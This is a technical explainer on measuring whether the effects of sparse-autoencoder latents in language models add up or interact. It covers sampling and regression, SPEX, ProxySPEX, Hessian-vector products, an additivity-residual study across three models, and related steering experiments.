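The regression assumes that effects involving three or more latents are small and treats them as noise. With M coalitions, the standard error of a pair's score is at least about 4/√M times the standard deviation of what the pairs leave unexplained. For 256 coalitions, that minimum is a quarter of the standard deviation, and halving it takes four times as many runs. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of fitting coalitions from 224 to 256, the pairwise formula's accuracy in ranking unseen coalitions changed by only 0.14%, but their estimate of the variation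 it left unexplained changed by about 21%. They therefore rely on the comparison between models and do not treat the estimate of unexplained variation as precise.

With 100 latents, the formula has 5,051 coefficients, so plain regression needs at least 5,051 model runs. Measuring every pair directly in the full context takes 5,051 runs, but regression averages over many contexts.

Penalizing the size of the coefficients can make it possible to fit them with fewer runs than there are coefficients. The usual version, the LASSO, sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which works if few pairs interact. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) recommend it when there are few players and only small sets interact. They fit Fourier coefficients instead of the θ's above, and found that this usually predicted outputs better than regressions for Faith-Banzhaf or Faith-Shap. But the LASSO still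 needs a list of every candidate set, which gets long when the sets are larger, since 100 players form 4,950 pairs and 75 million sets of five.

### SPEX: decoding a sparse Fourier spectrum

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, finds the large Fourier coefficients in three steps, without listing the candidates. At p = 1/2, the Fourier function of a set is +1 if a coalition leaves out an even number of the set's members and −1 if it leaves out an odd number. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that they belong to small sets.

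The first step sorts the coefficients into bins. It draws eight random groups of players, then starts from the empty coalition and flips each possible combination of groups. Flipping a player once makes it present, and flipping it again makes it absent. This gives 256 coalitions. Many Fourier functions take the same values on all 256, apart from a possible overall sign, so these runs alone cannot separate their coefficients. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs therefore returns 256 sums of coefficients, one per bin. If large coefficients are rare, many bins contain only one large coefficient.

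The second step identifies the set of players behind a large coefficient. The method flips one more group of players in all 256 coalitions and runs the model again. The coefficient changes sign if its set shares an odd number of players with that group. Flipping players one at a time would reveal the set's members, but would take 100 repetitions for 100 players. Kang and colleagues instead take the groups from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, which needs only 40 repetitions. The code can identify the set even when small coefficients in the same bin corrupt some of the signs, provided the number of wrong signs plus the size of the set is at most five.

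The third step repeats the process with other random groupings, for three groupings in total. Once SPEX has decoded a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the bins that contain it in all three groupings. Some of those bins may then contain only one large coefficient, which SPEX can decode. SPEX stops when no bin yields a new coefficient.

The number of runs for n players is about C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂ n, where C is the number of groupings, 2ᵇ is the number of bins and t is the limit on set size and errors. With C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, it takes 31,488 runs for 100 players and 43,008 for 1,000. The computation after the runs grows as s × d × n × log n, where s is the number of large coefficients and d is the size of the largest set. Listing all the sets would take computation that grows as nᵈ.

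These settings are wasteful for a small number of latents. With 16 players, they require 21,504 runs, about a third of all possible coalitions. If the goal is only to score pairs in the full context, measuring them directly takes fewer runs for up to about 265 players. The low setting b = 4 takes 1,968 runs for 100 players, with some loss of accuracy.

A pair's Banzhaf index is four times its Fourier coefficient, and the other indices are weighted sums of the coefficients of sets containing the pair. Kang and colleagues prefer to estimate Fourier coefficients because noise in the outputs affects them less than it affects Harsanyi dividends. Ren and colleagues show that the dividend of a set of k players adds and subtracts the outputs of 2ᵏ coalitions, so if the noise in each output is independent, the noise in the dividend has 2ᵏ times the variance of the noise in a single output.

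Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on inputs. They masked words in film reviews, sentences in Wikipedia articles from the question-answering task HotpotQA, and words in passages from DROP, another question-answering task. They measured R², the share of output variation across 10,000 random masks that the fitted formula predicts. The second-order column below shows results for a pairwise regression, which required too much computation for longer inputs.

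| Task and number of players | First order | Second order | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | not run | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | not run | 0.63 |
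| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | not run | 0.55 |

On the shorter film reviews, pairs account for most of the improvement over single words. On the longer question-answering inputs, SPEX leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained, so its list of interactions there is incomplete, but it does find relevant ones. Human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, and the ten strongest SPEX interactions matched these sentences better than the top ten from third-order Faith-Banzhaf or Faith-Shap.

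### ProxySPEX: fitting trees first

Tens of thousands of runs are still too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, a follow-up by the SPEX group, reduce the number by adding an assumption of hierarchy: when a set of players interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually have large coefficients too. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw coalitions at random and run the model on each.
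2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in tests on film reviews and image captions.
4. Optionally, refit the retained coefficients to the original outputs by regression, if this lowers the error in cross-validation.

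The third step needs no further model runs. It works from each tree's leaves back to its root. Where the tree splits on player i, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients of sets without i, and half their difference (present minus absent) gives those of sets with i. For example, a tree for the AND of A and B might split on A first. If A is absent, the output is 0. If A is present, a split on B gives 0 or 1, so that branch has a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of 1/2 for B. Combining the branches gives 1/4 for the constant and for the coefficients of A, B and the pair. Four times the pair's coefficient is 1, which is the second difference of an AND. T trees of depth d produce at most on the order of T × 4ᵈ coefficients.

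Trees suit hierarchical interactions because the fitting procedure adds one player at a time. In an AND of A and B, A has an effect alone, so splitting on A reduces the error and reveals the effect of B. In an exclusive-or, the pair has a coefficient but neither player does alone, so splitting on A does not reduce the error and the procedure will probably choose another player. As expected, boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random sets of five players and no effects from smaller sets.

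To test for hierarchy in real models, Butler and colleagues took the sets with the largest coefficients found by SPEX and removed one player from each set in turn. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. The test used 20 inputs for each of two tasks and included only fits with an R² above 0.9, so the result describes cases that SPEX already handled well.

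ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs on film reviews and image captions. It was only about three times faster for the small text model and five times faster for the image-caption model, because fitting trees takes longer than SPEX's decoding. The experiments used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 players. Across four tasks, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs about 15–25% better than a LASSO limited to single effects. Removing the features ProxySPEX selected changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those the LASSO selected.

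Keeping only the largest coefficients discards many small ones that can add up. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX that calculates the chosen index directly from the trees. ProxySPEX approaches ProxySHAP's accuracy only by keeping nearly all the coefficients, which takes much more computation.

### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

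Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. They ran separate experiments on layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, treating the 96 heads in each group as players. To remove a head, they set its output to zero and scaled up the remaining heads in that layer to compensate. The value function was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Each ablation took 1.7 seconds, so the 5,000 random ablations for each group took about two and a half hours on one H100 processor.

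They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep and measured accuracy on the other 111 questions. ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than a first-order LASSO fitted to the same ablations, for every group of layers and every number of heads retained. It also beat the best of 5,000 randomly chosen sets of heads. With 111 questions, each question is worth almost a percentage point, so the consistency across settings is better evidence than the difference in any one setting.

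The fitted coefficients also show that interactions account for a markedly larger share of output variation in deeper layers, mostly because of interactions between heads in the same layer. Part of this share may come from how heads were removed. If scaling depends on how many heads remain, removing one head changes the contribution of every other head in its layer, which creates interactions within the layer even when the heads' effects would otherwise be additive. The scaling applied to every group of layers, so it does not by itself explain the increase with depth.

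Some tasks do not require measuring interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only single effects to look for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for mathematics. With 300 evaluations covering all 1,024 heads, its method did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations covering 96 heads. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual number of evaluations in this comparison, but the result does show that finding a few important heads can take far fewer evaluations than finding out how they combine.

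### Whether interactions are sparse

The evidence of sparsity is fairly strong for inputs. Ren and colleagues chose ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and calculated all 1,024 dividends. On average, only 29 to 51 of them exceeded 5% of the largest, depending on the language model. Their theory's upper limits were much looser, at 184 to 293. The condition that average confidence rises as more words become visible held for 85–90% of the sentences. Where it failed, the number of sizeable dividends rose to between 43 and 80, which is still sparse. In the SPEX tests, film reviews of 128 to 255 words had an average of 114 nonzero Fourier coefficients, fewer than one per word.

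A proof that dividends are sparse does not guarantee that SPEX will work, because SPEX relies on sparse Fourier coefficients. An AND of ten players, for example, has a single dividend but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. The reverse can also happen. An output that depends only on whether the number of players present is odd or even has a dividend for every set but, apart from a constant, only one Fourier coefficient, which belongs to the set of all players. Ren and colleagues list this parity function among their exceptions, along with random noise, periodic functions and an OR of many players.

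There is evidence that interactions between latents are mostly of low order, meaning that small sets of latents account for most of the effect. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms in their regression with 120 randomly chosen triples, the predictions got worse in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. But low-order interactions need not be sparse. If all 120 pairs had small effects of similar size, a LASSO or SPEX would miss most of them. Interactions are also not always of low order. In the steering experiment by Ma and colleagues, single and pair effects together left 39% of the variation unexplained.

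Neither SPEX paper tested latents, and the closest components they tested were attention heads. An experimenter who applies these methods to latents should hold out some coalitions and compare the fit's predictions on them with those of a first-order formula. R² alone is not enough, because if single effects explain 95% of the variation, a fit with an R² of 0.95 may contain no accurate pair scores.

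Instead of sparsity, Heidari and Rabusseau assume that players interact mainly with their neighbours on a graph. For molecules, their method came very close to the exact Shapley values with as few as 50 runs. Latents don't come with such a graph, so an experimenter would have to supply one.

Even accurate scores may be hard to use. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose five levels of evidence for interpretation methods. They judge that SPEX partly meets three and does not address the other two, citing the small number of datasets and the difficulty of interpreting combinations of words. Yu co-authored both SPEX papers.

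### One Hessian-vector product per latent

With access to gradients, an experimenter can obtain one latent's curvature with every other latent in a single calculation. The pair score vᵢᵀHvⱼ needs the Hessian H only through the product Hvᵢ, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP). To compute it, take the gradient ∇F of the output with respect to the activation, multiply it by the direction vᵢ to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to the activation again:

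Hvᵢ = ∇(vᵢᵀ∇F)

Multiplying the Hessian with respect to the activation by latent i's decoder direction vᵢ gives a vector of the same length as the activation. The dot product of this vector with each decoder direction vⱼ gives the curvature between latents i and j. Computing the Hessian-vector product takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient, and the dot products take very little in comparison.

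For 100 active latents, 100 Hessian-vector products (HVPs) cover all 4,950 pairs. Scoring every pair in the dictionary takes fewer than one HVP per latent. In the Gemma model, each activation has 2,304 entries, so 2,304 HVPs give the complete Hessian at that position, and multiplying it by the decoder directions gives all 134 million pair scores. If the experimenter then multiplies these scores by the current latent values, pairs with inactive latents score zero. Without that step, their scores measure how the output would respond if the inactive latents switched on slightly.

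Using the curvature at one point assumes that it represents the effect of removing both latents, which fails near saturation. A variant computes gradients at two points, one with latent i present and one with it removed. Multiplying the difference between these gradients by zⱼvⱼ gives the change in latent j's first-order effect, for every j at once. This accounts for the full removal of latent i, but still relies on a linear approximation for latent j. For the smooth AND from the previous section, the slope in B is the same at both points, so the variant gives exactly 0, although the second difference is 0.98.

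Hessian-vector products are most useful for choosing which pairs of latents to measure directly. With 100 latents, measuring second differences for only the 200 highest-scoring pairs takes at most 301 runs, compared with 5,051 for all pairs. This selection will miss pairs whose curvature is hidden by saturation, but measuring some random pairs as well can show how often this happens.

Averaging along a path, as Integrated Hessians does, loses much of the compute saved by using Hessian-vector products (HVPs). With 50 points on the path and 100 latents, this requires 5,000 HVPs. Measuring every pair directly requires about the same number of model runs, and each HVP takes more compute than a run.

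Janizek and colleagues reported the opposite ranking in 2020, comparing running times on a five-layer network with 128 units per layer. They scored all pairs for 1,000 inputs with 5, 50 or 500 features. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives with few features but became more practical as the number of features grew. They estimated that sampling the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours with 500 features. The competing methods needed at least one forward pass per pair, while a graphics processor could compute the Hessian in parallel. That advantage has since shrunk because other methods use each model run for many pairs. Specialised code also makes Shapley-Taylor scores fast enough for the crosscoder study.

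### Choosing a method

The limits in this table are rough guides based on the run counts above. The SPEX figures use b = 8.

| Players | Gradients needed? | Interactions wanted | Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 | No | Any order, exact | Run every coalition | Up to 4,096 runs |
| 13 to 50 | No | Pairs, averaged over contexts | Regression on sampled coalitions | Twice the number of coefficients: about 270 runs for 16 players, 2,550 for 50 |
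| Up to about 250 | No | Pairs, with all other players present | Direct second differences | 5,051 runs for 100 players |
| 50 to 1,000 | No | Any order, if smaller subsets also matter | ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 players |
| 100 to 1,000 | No | Any order, if few sets matter | SPEX | 31,488 runs for 100 players, 43,008 for 1,000 |
| 100 or more active latents | Yes | The strongest pairs | HVPs, then direct second differences | One HVP per latent, plus up to one run per selected pair and one per latent |
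| A whole dictionary | Yes | Pairs, for small changes only | HVPs for the full Hessian | One HVP per entry of the activation |

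## Testing whether latent effects add up in language models

People usually study SAE latents one at a time and then combine what they have learned. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024) argued that an interpretable SAE needs "independent additivity", meaning that people can understand each latent separately. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues tested whether the latents' effects on a language model's output also add up. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply yet.

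### The additivity residual

The additivity residual (SAR) is the share of the output's variation across coalitions that a formula of a given order leaves unexplained. To define it, keep each latent with probability 1/2 and let V be the variance of the resulting outputs. Let aᵣ be the formula that comes closest to v(S) on average, using a constant and one term for every set of up to r latents. Then

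SARᵣ = average of (v(S) − aᵣ(S))² / V

SAR₁ is the fraction of variance left unexplained after adding up the effects of single latents, and SAR₂ is the fraction left after including pairs as well. If SAR₁ is 0.05, single effects explain 95% of the variance.

Ma and colleagues prove an exact link between this residual and interactions. The best formula of order r keeps the Fourier coefficients of sets up to size r, so the residual consists of the squares of all the others:

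SARᵣ = (1/V) × Σ (average Δ_B)² / 4ᵏ

Here the sum runs over every set B of k latents, for all k greater than r. For a pair, Δ_B is the second difference. For a larger set it is the corresponding difference of differences, and the average runs over all combinations of the latents outside B. The improvement from adding pairs is therefore

SAR₁ − SAR₂ = (1/16V) × Σ (average Δᵢⱼ)²

where each average second difference is the pair's Banzhaf index. For the output that needs three latents together, SAR₁ is 4/7 and SAR₂ is 1/7. Because the formula averages before squaring, an interaction that changes sign with context does not count towards the pair. In the majority vote among three latents, single effects leave 25% of the variance unexplained and pairs explain none of it.

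A second theorem limits how badly a formula can misrank coalitions, which matters because someone choosing which latents to keep may only need to know which of two coalitions gives the higher output. The ordering error is measured over many random pairs of coalitions. It is the fraction of the total squared difference between paired outputs that comes from pairs the formula ties or ranks in the wrong order. For each such pair, the formula's estimate of the difference is wrong by at least the size of the difference, so the ordering error of the best formula of order r is at most SARᵣ. In practice the error was far below this limit. For single-latent formulas it was between 0.0003 and 0.0036, at least 20 times smaller than the corresponding residuals.

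### Six behaviours in three models

The main experiments used Gemma-3 4B at layer 22, Mistral-7B at layer 24 and Llama-3.1 8B at layer 21, all roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through the model. The six behaviours were copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun in a biography, completing a fact from the CounterFact dataset, naming the recipient in a sentence about two people (indirect object identification, or IOI), and comparing two numbers. The output was a logit difference for every behaviour except fact completion, where it was the logit of the target word alone.

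For each prompt, Ma and colleagues ran the model on 384 random coalitions of the 16 strongest latents at one token position. They fitted the formulas to 256 of these by least squares and computed the residuals on the other 128. They used 1,000 prompts per setting for the main residuals and fewer for the other comparisons.

Two checks support the procedure. The estimates matched the true values on artificial outputs built to have a first-order residual of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. When the experimenters replaced the model's remaining layers with a linear readout, which cannot create interactions, the residual was zero to about 12 decimal places.

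The table gives the median first-order residual for each setting.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Pronoun choice | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Facts | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| IOI | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

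The residual was higher for facts than for copying and agreement in all three models. That may partly reflect the choice of output, since a single logit includes changes that would cancel in a logit difference.

These percentages can understate interactions. If the only two players are the invented latents A and B at "cabinet", whose second difference was −0.6, SAR₁ is 3%, a typical value in the table. But removing both latents lowers the output by 2.4, a third more than the 1.8 that the separate removals predict. The residual is small because it squares the interaction and compares it with the variation across all four states, most of which the single effects explain. A residual of a few per cent is encouraging for ranking coalitions, but it doesn't mean that joint effects are within a few per cent of the sum of the single effects.

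### Comparison with rotated latents

A low residual might have nothing to do with the SAE, because if the remaining layers respond almost linearly in this region, any division of the activation into 16 parts would look additive. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the latents with random rotations, which mix the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors with the same span and the same sum. Because the sum is unchanged, the full and empty coalitions give the same activations as before.

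The test used 100 prompts and eight rotations per prompt, and the latents had a lower median residual than the rotations in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The gap was widest in Mistral, where the residual was 2.2% with latents and 12.0% with rotations for agreement, and 2.4% and 14.1% for pronouns. The gap was slight in two cases, number comparison in Mistral (6.5% and 6.6%) and IOI in Gemma (2.1% and 2.4%).

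If the output is a quadratic function of the activation, rotation changes neither the variance due to single effects nor the total squared curvature. It only moves curvature between each part's own response and the interactions among parts. In that case, a lower residual for the latents would mean that more of the curvature is in the response to individual latents. A measurement with only two states, present and absent, does not count that curvature as interaction.

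This comparison is imperfect because a coalition of rotated vectors can set latents to values that never occur, whereas a coalition of real latents sets each one to zero or to its actual value. With three latents, for one possible rotation, keeping only the first vector sets the first latent to −1/3 of its actual value and the other two to 2/3 of theirs. The edits are equally large on average, but some of the extra interaction may arise because the network responds unusually to negative latent values. A rotation is still a useful control for the number and size of the edits.

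### How much pairs improve the predictions

Ma and colleagues compared the formulas by rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs on the unseen coalitions. Adding the 120 pair terms raised rank fidelity in all 18 combinations, from 0.9782 to 0.9959 on average. The first-order formula already predicted the ranking very well, so there was little room to improve.

The benefit is clearer in two other measures. The formula wrongly predicted whether the output would be above or below that of the unmodified model for 5.1% of coalitions, down from 9.0%. Selection regret, which is the loss from choosing the coalition that the formula ranks highest instead of the one that is actually best, fell from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range of outputs.

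The first-order residual also indicates which prompts need pairwise terms. Rank fidelity for the single-latent formula was 0.979 to 0.994, depending on the model, in the tenth of prompts with the lowest residuals, and 0.929 to 0.954 in the tenth with the highest. This relation is partly built in, because both measures are computed from the same predictions on the same coalitions.

### Why rankings are more stable than residuals

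The pairwise formula has 137 coefficients, and 256 coalitions are not many for estimating them. Ma and colleagues repeated the fit with fewer coalitions to see how much this mattered:

| Coalitions fitted | Left unexplained by pairs | Corrected for fitting error | Rank fidelity | Pairs improve ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.07% | 0.42% | 0.9783 | 9 of 18 |
| 192 | 1.52% | 0.43% | 0.9885 | 17 of 18 |
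| 224 | 1.10% | 0.43% | 0.9915 | 18 of 18 |
| 256 | 0.92% | 0.42% | 0.9929 | 18 of 18 |

(The last rank fidelity differs slightly from the 0.9959 above, probably because the two summaries combine prompts differently.)

The "corrected" column is an addition to the paper's figures. The error on unseen coalitions comes from the joint effects of three or more latents and from inaccuracy in the fitted coefficients. For least squares with 137 coefficients and M randomly drawn coalitions, the inaccurate coefficients inflate the error by a factor of roughly (M − 1)/(M − 138), which is 7.2 for 160 coalitions and 2.2 for 256. Dividing the error in each row by this factor gives nearly the same result. So the drop from 3.07% to 0.92% comes almost entirely from better estimates of the coefficients, and the true residual is probably less than half the error measured for the largest fit. The inaccurate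 coefficients also make the study's estimates of how much pairs explain too low.

Rankings change much less than residuals because they are already close to perfect. When the residual R, the share of variance a formula leaves unexplained, is small, the formula's correlation with the true output is about 1 − R/2. Lowering R from 1.10% to 0.92% cuts it by a sixth but raises the correlation by only about a thousandth. Ma and colleagues found the same contrast when they drew five new sets of 384 coalitions for each of 50 prompts in nine settings. For a given prompt, the first-order residual typically varied by 14% of its average and the second-order residual by 18%, while rank fidelity varied by less than 0.4%. The stability of the rankings is good evidence that pairs help, but rankings are stable partly because they are insensitive to small changes in the residual.

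### Earlier and later layers

The low residuals at the main layers do not hold throughout the models.

| Model and behaviour | Earliest layer tested | Main layer | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B (layers 9, 22, 29): copying | 11.2% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-3 4B: facts | 17.2% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-3 4B: IOI | 22.6% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B: comparing numbers | 20.5% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
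| Mistral-7B (layers 8, 24): copying | 17.7% | 2.0% | same layer |
| Mistral-7B: facts | 26.6% | 5.5% | same layer |
| Mistral-7B: IOI | 12.7% | 1.5% | same layer |
| Llama-3.1 8B (layers 8, 21, 27): copying | 20.0% | 4.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B: facts | 28.2% | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B: IOI | 21.5% | 4.2% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B: comparing numbers | 32.3% | 5.6% | 21.5% |

An edit in an early layer passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output, so its residual should be larger. Like those of the latents, the rotations' residuals fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons, which supports this explanation. Early interactions also involve larger groups of latents. For IOI in Mistral, pairs accounted for 34% of the first-order residual at layer 8 and 76% at layer 24.

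Llama is the main exception. Its residuals rise again between layers 21 and 27, and for copying, the last value is higher than the first. The paper does not explain why. Gemma's residuals show a milder rise for three of its four behaviours. The main layers of these two models are therefore among the most additive that the study tested, and anyone working at another layer would need to measure the residual there.

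The results for copying were similar in four smaller models. The residual fell from 30% to 1.3% in GPT-2 Small and from 14% to less than 0.1% in Pythia-70M.

### Reconstruction quality is a poor guide

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its latents' effects are not additive. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B on copying, agreement and IOI. For each prompt, they measured the share of the activation's variance that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and correlated it with errors in the first-order predictions. This share had correlations of −0.11 to −0.01 with predicting the wrong direction and below 0.03 with selection regret. The additivity residual had higher correlations with both, at 0.27 to 0.43 and 0.20 to 0.24.

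The comparison slightly favours the additivity residual because it is calculated from the same predictions as the errors it is meant to forecast. The removal rule also matters, since subtraction leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation and a poor reconstruction therefore cannot damage the output directly. Reconstruction quality would probably have mattered more if the experimenters had rebuilt the activation from the latents.

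### Which latents and coalitions the results cover

The residuals cover only the 16 strongest latents on each prompt, which may not be typical. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that the most dominant latents in an SAE are also the most often redundant. In standard ReLU SAEs, 26% of the ten most dominant latents belonged to a redundant pair. For example, an SAE may split the concept of colour among several latents that each respond in a different context. So interactions among the top 16 could differ from those among weaker latents, or between a strong latent and a weak one.

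The measurement also covers only one layer and token position per prompt. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, notes that a model can recover the same information from other tokens after an ablation. In its preliminary check, removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it. When other positions compensate like this, all the measured effects shrink, and the measurement still doesn't detect interactions between positions.

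A typical coalition lacks about eight of the 16 latents, so the residual is an average over heavily edited activations. It is weak evidence of what happens when one or two latents are removed from an otherwise intact model. Ma and colleagues raised the probability of keeping each latent to 0.75 in nine settings, and pairs still improved the rankings in all of them. At that probability, a coalition still lacks four latents on average.

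The study measures the combined size of all the interactions, so a residual of 5% could come from one strong interaction between two meaningful latents or from slight curvature shared by all 120 pairs. It plots the effects of removing individual latents and pairs for four prompts, but does not identify a mechanism behind any pair.

### Steering with 16 latents at once

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding latent directions to its activations. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) choose latents whose activity correlates with correct answers, and add each one's direction multiplied by its average value on correctly answered questions. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with up to ten answer options, Llama-3.1 8B scored 32.1% without steering and 32.6% with the single best latent. Adding one latent in each of 31 layers raised the score to 34.7%. Keeping only the five latents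 that had each improved accuracy when added alone gave the best result, 35.1%.

Ma and colleagues took 16 of these latents, each from a different layer, and measured accuracy for 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations, using 100 questions from each of 14 subjects. They used half of the combinations for fitting and the other half for testing.

| Formula | Variation left unexplained | Rank fidelity | Ordering error |
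|---|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 64% | 0.5874 | 0.1444 |
| Single latents and pairs | 39% | 0.7790 | 0.0606 |

Here the effects of single latents predict the combined effect poorly, and including pairwise interactions improves the prediction much more than it did when removing latents. This still leaves 39% of the variation unexplained. Applying the same correction for fitting error as before lowers this to about 28%, which would be the share due to interactions among three or more latents.

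The steering test differs from the removal tests in several ways that could make effects less additive. For example, its latents are in different layers, so each addition changes the activations that later additions act on. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) warn in *ReSAE* of a related problem: replacing activations at several layers at once can produce interactions that single-layer results do not predict.

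Another difference is that the output is accuracy, which changes only when the model's preferred answer changes. A small addition may therefore do nothing until a second one pushes an answer past the threshold. The total gain in Cho and colleagues' experiment was about three percentage points, or 42 questions out of 1,400. If the combinations here differ by similarly few questions, much of the interaction may come from these thresholds. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy would help separate the two explanations. Ma and colleagues mention higher probabilities for correct answers across five benchmarks in their abstract, but they report steering results only for MMLU-Pro accuracy.

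Including pairs had inconsistent effects across subjects. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but fell in four of the 14 subjects, including law, where it dropped from 0.51 to 0.42. The declines probably occurred because accuracy on 100 questions is too coarse to estimate 137 coefficients well. The share of variation that single effects leave unexplained is also uncertain. It was 64% in the main experiment, but a separate test with fewer combinations found 26% for six latents and 78% for 16.

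### Other evidence from steering

Many studies have found that steering with more latents can be worse than steering with fewer, but this alone does not show that latents interact. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with between 100 and 1,500 latents, ranked by statistical scores. As they added latents, performance rose quickly, then levelled off or declined. When they kept the top 50 and drew another 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150, some of the 32 sets did better than the top 100. Additive effects could produce both results if the scores rank latents badly and some latents are harmful.

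Choosing better individual latents can improve steering substantially. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested how much amplifying each latent promotes the words associated with it. Discarding latents that scored poorly on this test raised a steering score for Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, without accounting for how latents combine.

In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, steering some single latents corrected more answers than steering all the selected latents together. This result is harder to reconcile with additivity. A latent cannot correct fewer than zero answers, so if effects were additive, the whole set would do at least as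 well as its best member. However, the steering strength may have differed between the two conditions, so the comparison does not isolate an interaction between latents.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a smaller set of latents. They steered with one latent at a time, recorded which others became more active in the same and later layers, and favoured latents that many others activated. Eight latents chosen this way worked better together than any of them alone. Across models, the method beat the best existing method that steers with many latents by 18% on average. They describe these links as interactions, but they measured the indirect effect of one latent on another, not a second difference.

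Work that combines whole steering vectors, one per behaviour, has produced mixed results. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the vectors for a concise and an expert tone point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.45, while those for a casual and an empathetic tone overlap, with a cosine of 0.46. Adding such vectors can cancel or exaggerate part of the change. Because this depends on the vectors' directions, it would happen even if the model's output were linear and every second difference were zero. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that simple addition works reliably for language, conciseness and jailbreaking if each vector is applied at a suitable layer and strength.

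Latents can also combine as intended. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, identify groups of latents that are active together. An earlier version, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used questions about facts such as a country's capital. Amplifying a group for a different country together with a group for a different relation produced the answer for the new combination. This combined effect need not be additive, because the right answer depends on both the country and the relation.

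The most carefully controlled evidence of a joint effect comes from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They studied three latents in Qwen3-1.7B that respond to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. Steering against any one of them left unrelated tasks intact. Steering against all three at the same strength per latent damaged those tasks. In 7 of 72 outputs, a recipe kept its layout but listed meaningless codes instead of ingredients.

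The combined edit is almost twice as large as a single one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran controls of similar size. Random directions produced the codes in 6 of 2,400 outputs, and five other sets of three latents produced none in 360, although they damaged the text in other ways. The most important control for additivity, a single latent at double strength, produced the codes in 1 of 90 outputs. This rate is lower than for the three latents together, but the difference is uncertain with so few cases. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect appeared when they amplified three latents instead. This amplification damaged 58% of unrelated outputs, compared with none for a single latent at the same strength and 1.7% for random directions of matching size.

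Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the latents can substitute for one another, so the model fails only when it loses all three. A recipe probably activates none of them strongly. If so, steering against them removes nothing the model was using and instead pushes the activation to values that the latents never take. The damage may reflect how the network responds to those values.

None of these steering studies measured the sign of interactions across many pairs. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports such a test in a model trained on gene activity instead of text. In all 20 pairs, the effect of removing both latents was smaller than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone (median ratio 0.74). The latents in each pair came from the same biological pathway, so some redundancy is unsurprising, and unrelated latents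 might behave differently.

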